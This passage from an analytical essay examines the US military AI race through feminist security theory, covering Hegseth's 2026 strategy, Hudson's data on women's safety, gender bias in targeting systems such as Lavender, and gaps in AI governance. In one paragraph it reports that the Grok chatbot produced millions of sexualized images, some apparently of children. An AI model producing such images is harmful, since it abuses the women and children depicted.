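Without such fieldwork, a reader can still easily apply Cohn's questions to a single text, though the answers would be an illustration rather than a finding. The six-page AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January (US Department of War, 2026) is a good candidate. He calls military AI a race and wants the United States to dominate it.

Hegseth tells his officials to measure speed above all, whereas Cohn's strategists counted missiles. The department's AI office must report monthly on "deployment velocity" and on how quickly projects move from one version to the next. It must be able to put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use the systems and on their "mission impact", which he doesn't define. He sets no measure of how often a system picks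 the wrong target.

The words "casualties", "safety", "peace" and "China" never appear in the document. "Civilian" appears once, referring to the department's own employees. "Escalate", which in nuclear strategy refers to a war getting worse, appears twice, both times meaning to send a problem up to a superior. One of the seven flagship projects, on simulation, is called Ender's Foundry, presumably after *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy wipes out an alien species while believing he is in a training exercise.

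Hegseth lists testing and certification, along with slow contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" that his staff must eliminate. He wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and he considers moving too slowly more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. One heading reads "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Another project is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure". This contrast is almost exactly the one Millar and Shires found in the cyber debate, and it is the closest link between their study and AI.

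Hegseth doesn't mention the people whom these weapons might hit. He describes American soldiers as "warfighters" whom AI will make more lethal, but never as people whom a faulty system might kill. More surprisingly for a feminist reader, the male protector is missing too. Apart from general references to national security, he doesn't mention anyone who needs protecting. His admiration for small teams, competition and rule-breaking is closer to the tech ideal. In the press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry".

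Much of this has an innocent explanation. Hegseth was writing to senior managers about buying and using software, and the military has other rules about civilians. A hospital director's memo about buying scanners faster might not mention patient deaths either, though it would alarm people if it listed safety tests among the obstacles. To turn the illustration into a finding, several readers who didn't know the theory would have to compare this strategy with earlier ones, Chinese ones, and memos from civilian agencies in a hurry.

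### Would they race anyway?

The AI race might happen whatever vocabulary people used to describe it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a possible security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to make itself safer frighten the other into doing the same. A government of women would face the same fear. Some writers believe that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the world. If leaders in Washington and Beijing think so too, neither can comfortably wait. AI makes the problem worse because governments can't count it as they count planes or missiles, so each can easily misjudge how far ahead the other is. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two races, one between a few companies and one between the superpowers, and writes that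 only money and physical limits now hold them back.

Fear of falling behind is a simpler explanation than the feminist one, and it probably accounts for most of the pressure to compete. But it depends on beliefs that may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The AI researcher Katja Grace argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a purely selfish competitor. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she therefore doubts that the situation is an arms race, even though the people in it say they are racing. If she is right, fear of falling behind is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves open why racing seems like common sense.

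Feminists reply that rivalry creates the problem, while gender affects which answers seem reasonable. An inspection agreement or a slower schedule may sound soft before anyone has assessed whether it would work. Recent American policy is consistent with this reply. In June 2026 President Trump replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. China was a rival under both presidents, so rivalry alone can't explain the difference.

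Gender does not necessarily explain the difference, because the party in power had also changed, AI had become much more capable, and the two presidents had different allies in the industry. An experiment could separate these influences better than reading more documents would. Researchers could show officials the same proposal for a verified slowdown, describing it to some as restraint and to others as forcing China to accept inspections, and compare support. Even a large difference would show only that officials prefer proposals that sound tough, so the researchers would also have to ask whether officials found the restraint version unmanly.

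Critics can oppose the AI arms race without a theory of gender. Rendall and colleagues reason from the balance of power and conclude that the United States should cooperate on safety and avoid provoking a race. WILPF, which also opposes arms racing, could make the same argument on this point without referring to patriarchy.

### The men who asked to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His rivals Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed almost at once. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left the industry a few days earlier, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

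Neither explanation easily accounts for this. Companies in a desperate race would be unlikely to volunteer to slow down. And if restraint counts as feminine in a business that admires speed and risk, these men would probably have kept quiet, like the physicist who told Cohn he felt like a woman.

Those who stress rivalry have the better answer: the offers came with conditions. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic has proposed a pause only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped, since a company that paused alone would fall behind. Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In China, the state-run newspaper Global Times treated the September calls as a trick. Its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argues that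 the companies wanted to protect their dominance of the market, and points out that they were still adding computing power and preparing new models. A state newspaper has its own reasons to say so, but its suspicion shows how rivalry makes even an offer to slow down look like a competitive move.

A feminist might answer that Amodei, Altman and Musk were free to sound cautious because they had already proved themselves by building the technology. That is plausible, but a theory that predicts silence about restraint is hard to disprove if it also explains away the cases where men speak about it. A better test is whether junior researchers, and women in particular, got the same hearing when they gave the same warning. Until someone checks, the episode is modest evidence against the idea that gender keeps restraint from being discussed, because these men did raise it, with conditions that rivalry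 explains.

### Feminist language in the nuclear weapons business

Amodei, Altman and Musk are all men, and Stephenson and Barry cite a figure that women hold only about a fifth of the technical jobs at major machine-learning companies. Nuclear weapons offer some evidence on whether the race would look different if women ran it, because women have reached the top in that field. Kjølv Egeland and Hebatalla Taha (2023) noted that in early 2022 women led three of the five biggest American arms contractors and the US Department of Energy, which maintains the warheads. The deputy secretary of defence, who was in charge of modernizing the arsenal, was also a woman.

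Egeland and Taha studied how weapons makers and the military have adopted feminist language. Lockheed Martin and Raytheon sponsored the Girl Scouts. The Air Force has marked International Women's Day by staffing its nuclear missile crews entirely with women. On the Instagram page of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, 51 pictures showed women and 41 showed men, although men outnumbered women two to one on its staff. The laboratories and contractors tweeted about "women" significantly more often than a comparison group of 50 large American companies.

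Egeland and Taha suspect that much of this is reputation management, though they allow that some of it is sincere. The tweets are inconclusive, because engineering employers short of staff also have an ordinary reason to try to recruit women. A comparison with civilian engineering firms would have been fairer than one with large companies in general. The evidence for their main point is stronger. Women took over many of the senior jobs and the publicity changed, but the institutions kept building and maintaining nuclear weapons. Egeland and Taha see little sign that more women will change US nuclear policy.

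An AI company run by women would have the same investors, the same competitors and the same fear of China. Women have a fair claim to those jobs whether or not the AI race slows down, but promoting them probably won't slow it.

The Pentagon has since reversed course. Hegseth's strategy states that diversity programmes have no place in the department, and the press release promises to "eradicate woke DEI" from its AI. Nuclear modernization has continued throughout. This fits Egeland and Taha's suspicion that the feminist language was largely superficial. It is also a problem for scholars who expect institutions to change what they build when they change how they talk about gender.

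## Statistics and records of harm: women's security, biased systems and AI targeting

Cohn, Roff, and Millar and Shires interpreted words or designs, so readers who doubt their interpretations can dismiss their findings. The American political scientist Valerie Hudson wanted to reach readers who think about security in terms of power and hard data, so she and her colleagues built a database on how countries treat women. In *Sex and World Peace* (2012), Hudson, Bonnie Ballif-Spanvill, Mary Caprioli and Chad Emmett argue that countries where women are safer are also more peaceful.

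### Women's safety as a predictor of peace

The WomanStats database took seven years to build and at first covered 174 countries. Brigham Young University's news release, *Does the safety of women predict the peacefulness of nations?*, describes how 56 undergraduates helped fill it from reports by governments and non-governmental organizations. The researchers wanted more than official crime figures, so for domestic violence they also recorded whether victims usually report it, how the law punishes it and whether the local culture approves of it.

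Two evaluators scored each country on women's physical security from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) and had to agree on the score. No country scored 0. The world average was 3.04, according to Hudson's *What Sex Means For World Peace* (2012), and the United States scored 2 because of domestic violence and rape.

*The Heart of the Matter* (Hudson, Caprioli and colleagues, 2009) compared women's physical security with three measures of peacefulness: the Global Peace Index, the part of that index about relations with neighbours, and a scale of how well states comply with treaties. The Global Peace Index did not yet rate every country, so the tests covered fewer than 174. Women's security predicted peacefulness better than a country's level of democracy, its wealth or the civilization it belonged to. Even so, it may leave most of the differences between countries unexplained.

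In a 2012 presentation on the book, Hudson and Emmett trace the link to groups of men who bond by fighting outsiders. Senior men have to control junior men while keeping them loyal, and violence against another group eases that tension. The 2009 article adds social learning, the idea that people copy the behaviour they see around them. On this account, men who get their way at home by force will expect force to work elsewhere.

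Hudson, Donna Lee Bowen and Perpetua Lynne Nielsen developed the theory in *The First Political Order* (2020). They describe a "Patrilineal/Fraternal Syndrome", a set of customs and institutions through which men build solidarity by keeping women subordinate, often by tracing descent through fathers. In a post for Columbia University Press, they argue that the syndrome can make violence and authoritarian rule seem normal in wider society. The book tests outcomes beyond war and peace, including the quality of government and the environment.

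### Objections to the statistics

War and disorder also make women less safe, so the causation could run the other way. Hudson and her co-authors conceded this in 2009, called their results preliminary and hoped to follow countries over time. By 2012 Hudson was writing that the evidence was too robust to ignore. But finding the same correlation in more studies doesn't show which factor causes the other, and critics who work with statistics complain that the tests rarely isolate a cause. Weak courts and police, for example, could both make women less safe and destabilize the state.

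The measures also overlap. The Global Peace Index counts homicide and violent crime, so a violent country will tend to score badly both on the index and on women's safety for the same reason. The results on treaties and relations with neighbours are better evidence because they mostly avoid this problem.

Violence against women is difficult to measure because a country that hides it can look safer than one that records it. The researchers' attention to reporting habits helps, but five possible scores are a crude summary of a country. Hudson, Bowen and Nielsen have also posted a notice that the original results chapter and data for their 2020 book contained a faulty variable for civilization and an error about colonial status. The faulty variable matters because civilization is one of the rival explanations that their theory is supposed to outperform. These errors don't show that their conclusion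 is wrong, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing the spreadsheets.

Many feminists object to treating "women" as one group. A single national score can't distinguish a rich woman in the capital from a poor one in a border province. Hudson's team partly addresses this by scoring physical safety, preference for sons, family law and other matters separately. In *The WomanStats Project Database*, Caprioli, Hudson and colleagues (2009) found that the effects of democracy and wealth varied with the type of violence. But separate scores for each kind of harm still don't distinguish between groups of women. In a review of *Sex and World Peace*, the political scientist Helen Kinsella (2013) praised the data but doubted the book's evolutionary explanation, which traces women's oppression to men's reproductive strategies. She argued that the data could be useful without it.

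Hudson and her co-authors estimated that India had lost 40 times as many lives to female infanticide and sex-selective abortion since 1980 as in its fight for independence and all its later wars. This claim doesn't depend on whether women's safety affects war. The comparison counts abortions as lives lost, which many people would dispute. Still, Hudson, like Cohn, shifts the focus from the safety of states to the safety of people.

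### What the correlation means for an AI race

Hudson's CV at Texas A&M University (2023) lists AI modelling among her methods, and she edited a book on AI and international politics in 1991. But her tests of women's security and peace don't include AI, and no well-known study by anyone else applies them to AI.

Such a study could ask whether countries where women are less safe buy more autonomous weapons or more often refuse to limit them. It would need comparable figures for many countries and would reveal a tendency across them, but it could not explain a race between two. The treatment of women usually changes over decades, while American AI policy changed sharply between one president and the next. The United States also scores better than the world average on women's safety, yet its government wants military dominance in AI. One exception doesn't refute a tendency, but the United States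 and China matter more to this race than all the other countries in the sample.

The theory could even intensify the rivalry. Hudson and Emmett propose replacing the "clash of civilizations" with a clash of "gender civilizations". In 2012 Hudson cited a forecast that China would soon lack more than 50 million young women, and suggested this would affect its stability and rise. An American official could easily use such claims to justify racing against a supposedly dangerous people. McInerney found the same framing, without the statistics, in American news about AI.

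### Two errors in military AI

Figures on individual AI systems relate more directly to the weapons than national averages do. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that some experts use "bias" to mean any skew, such as a self-driving car working best in London because it was trained there, while others use it only for a skew that treats some groups unfairly. Blanchard and Bruun recommend the second meaning for military AI because governments that raise the subject are mostly worried about unfairness.

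UNIDIR warns that autonomous weapons may mistake women for non-human objects, or civilian men for combatants. Most of the evidence for the first error comes from civilian products. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021), a report for UNIDIR, reviews this evidence in detail. The table compares some of the civilian findings with the military failures that researchers fear.

| Civilian finding | Possible military failure | Weak point in the inference |
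|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis programs made errors on under 1% of lighter-skinned men and up to 35% of darker-skinned women (2017) | A weapon doesn't recognize a woman as a person | The programs were guessing gender, not telling people from objects |
| A speech program was 70% more likely to recognize men's speech accurately (2016) | A cockpit doesn't respond to a woman pilot | An army could test and retrain its own system |
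| Hiring tools passed over qualified women | A recruiting program rejects women | Small, because the task is nearly the same |
| Image recognition fell from 97% to 50–55% accuracy on cluttered, oddly angled photographs (2019) | A system misreads a battlefield | The failure has nothing to do with gender |

The face-analysis result doesn't support UNIDIR's warning about women and objects very well, because a program that misclassifies a woman as a man has still recognized her as a person. That mistake could still be deadly in a war, because armies are readier to treat men as fighters.

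The numbers are also old. Chandler cites a later evaluation in which error rates were lower, though the programs still did worst on dark-skinned women. AI has improved a great deal since then. UNIDIR and SIPRI acknowledge that there is less research on military systems than on civilian ones. Outsiders can rarely repeat the civilian tests on military systems, because the systems and their data are often secret or belong to companies.

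UNIDIR's 2024 fact sheet reports a widely used statistic, that 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias. Chandler describes the same review as covering 133 *biased* systems. The 44% is therefore the share of biased systems whose bias involved gender, not an estimate of how common gender bias is in AI.

The case for the second error, treating civilian men as fighters, depends less on civilian products. Chandler describes an exercise in which military cadets programmed small robotic tanks, armed with spears, to attack balloons. Red balloons represented enemies and other colours represented civilians. Some cadets programmed their tanks to turn away from civilians, while others let them burst every balloon. Even the careful cadets had an easy task, because they could identify enemies by colour. Chandler notes that in Afghanistan, sex and age often helped determine who was an acceptable target.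 If engineers train a system on records from that war, it may learn to treat being a man of military age as a sign of an enemy, much as the tanks treated red.

Deleting sex from the records might not help, since a system can infer it from clothing or other clues. More complete records might not help either. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if an army has watched one district more closely than others, it will have found more targets there, and an accurate record of its past strikes will preserve the imbalance. This argument is an inference about future machines, based on how armies already classify people.

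### Uruzgan and Gaza

On 21 February 2010 American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed 23 people. The crew of a Predator drone had been watching the vehicles. In the radio transcript, the crew and the analysts watching its video debate whether some of the figures are children and report a group of "military-aged males" with no women. One crew member remarks that a boy of 12 or 13 with a gun is just as dangerous. The passengers were civilians, and some were women.

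In *Embodying Algorithmic War*, Wilcox (2017) uses the strike to challenge the hope that data and machines will remove prejudice from security decisions. She argues that ideas about gender and race still shape how people and machines together identify a threat, and so help make the killing possible.

The transcript supports what she says about the people. It provides little evidence about algorithms, because people made the fatal identifications from video. A defender of military AI could argue that a good image-recognition system would have noticed the women. The strike is also an unusual case. Gregory (2017) notes that two well-known books on drones open with it, and the *Los Angeles Times* had made the transcript public, which is rare. One transcript can't show how often crews talk this way.

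In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call into the Israeli army's use of targeting software in Gaza, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. He mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings and any woman on the list had to be a mistake.

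The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The army and the officers disagree most about whether people really checked the targets. The public can't settle the disagreement because the officers were anonymous and no outside body has audited the system.

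If the officers are right, the check could catch Lavender's mistakes about women but not about men, so a male teacher whom it had wrongly marked would still be approved as a target. This closely resembles UNIDIR's second error, but the fault lay partly in the procedure, since a 20-second check would have been inadequate even with better training data. Correct identification did not protect women either. The officers said that commanders had at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant and that the army often bombed targets at home with their families.

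### Abuse outside war, and the rules on AI

AI also harms women outside war. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and the total doesn't separate altered photographs of real women from pictures of invented people. By Hudson's definition this is a security problem in itself, because it concerns women's safety. The image counts don't show whether it also makes states less secure, for example by driving women out of politics.

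Jelena Cupać's December 2025 study, *The Gender Code*, found that the main international documents on AI treat gender unevenly. The OECD's principles, which the G20 largely copied, mention it once. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation gives it a policy chapter, and both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty refer to gender equality. Cupać sees a trend towards more explicit language, but the G7's 2023 principles and code of conduct don't mention gender. Some remedies, such as the AI Act's requirement to label deepfakes, also do little for the women harmed.

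The two binding instruments in Cupać's study leave a bigger gap on the arms race. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's treaty leaves out national defence. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not filled this gap. UNIDIR reports that delegates discussed gender bias in 2022 and 2023 but left it out of the final documents. In 2024 nine states, including Austria, Canada and Mexico, submitted a paper on how to address bias in these weapons.

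### Fairer weapons or none

Chandler proposes to bring military AI under the Women, Peace and Security agenda. This UN policy programme began with Security Council Resolution 1325 in 2000 and covers women's protection and participation in matters of war and peace. Under the proposal, reviewers would ask whether women took part in decisions about a system, whether its designers considered preventing conflict, and whether it protects men, women, boys and girls equally. The review would cover logistics, recruitment and relief work as well as weapons. Independent testers would use data other than the developers' and publish results by sex, age and race.

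Such testing can find faults that an average hides. In one of Chandler's examples, researchers found that a smile-detection program often wrongly labelled older men as smiling, and suggested correcting it with more photographs of older men. Military testers would have to report how often a system marks unarmed men as fighters. Reviewers who looked only at errors about women would have approved the check that Abraham's sources described.

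WILPF and other supporters of prohibition think a less biased weapon is no improvement. Chandler partly shares their discomfort, calling ethical AI "contradictory" in targeting because the system may help to kill the same people it must represent accurately. More accurate recognition of darker-skinned women would also make them easier to put under surveillance. And a successful review could help a government defend a weapon it should not have built.

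The objection is weakest for uses that don't involve force. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an aid program that judges need by mobile-phone activity may overlook people who have no phones. Correcting this would be a plain improvement. Even with weapons, fewer false identifications would save lives if the number of attacks stayed the same. But commanders who trust a system more may attack more often, so wrongful deaths could rise even as the error rate falls. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which effect is larger.

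Reform and prohibition are compatible up to a point. Chandler wants moratoriums or bans on systems that could cause or worsen gender-based harm, and argues that a ban on autonomous weapons alone would not cover most military AI. But her plan depends on armies being willing to be examined. In 2023 the Pentagon committed to minimizing unintended bias in its AI, but in his strategy Hegseth now treats testing as an obstacle.
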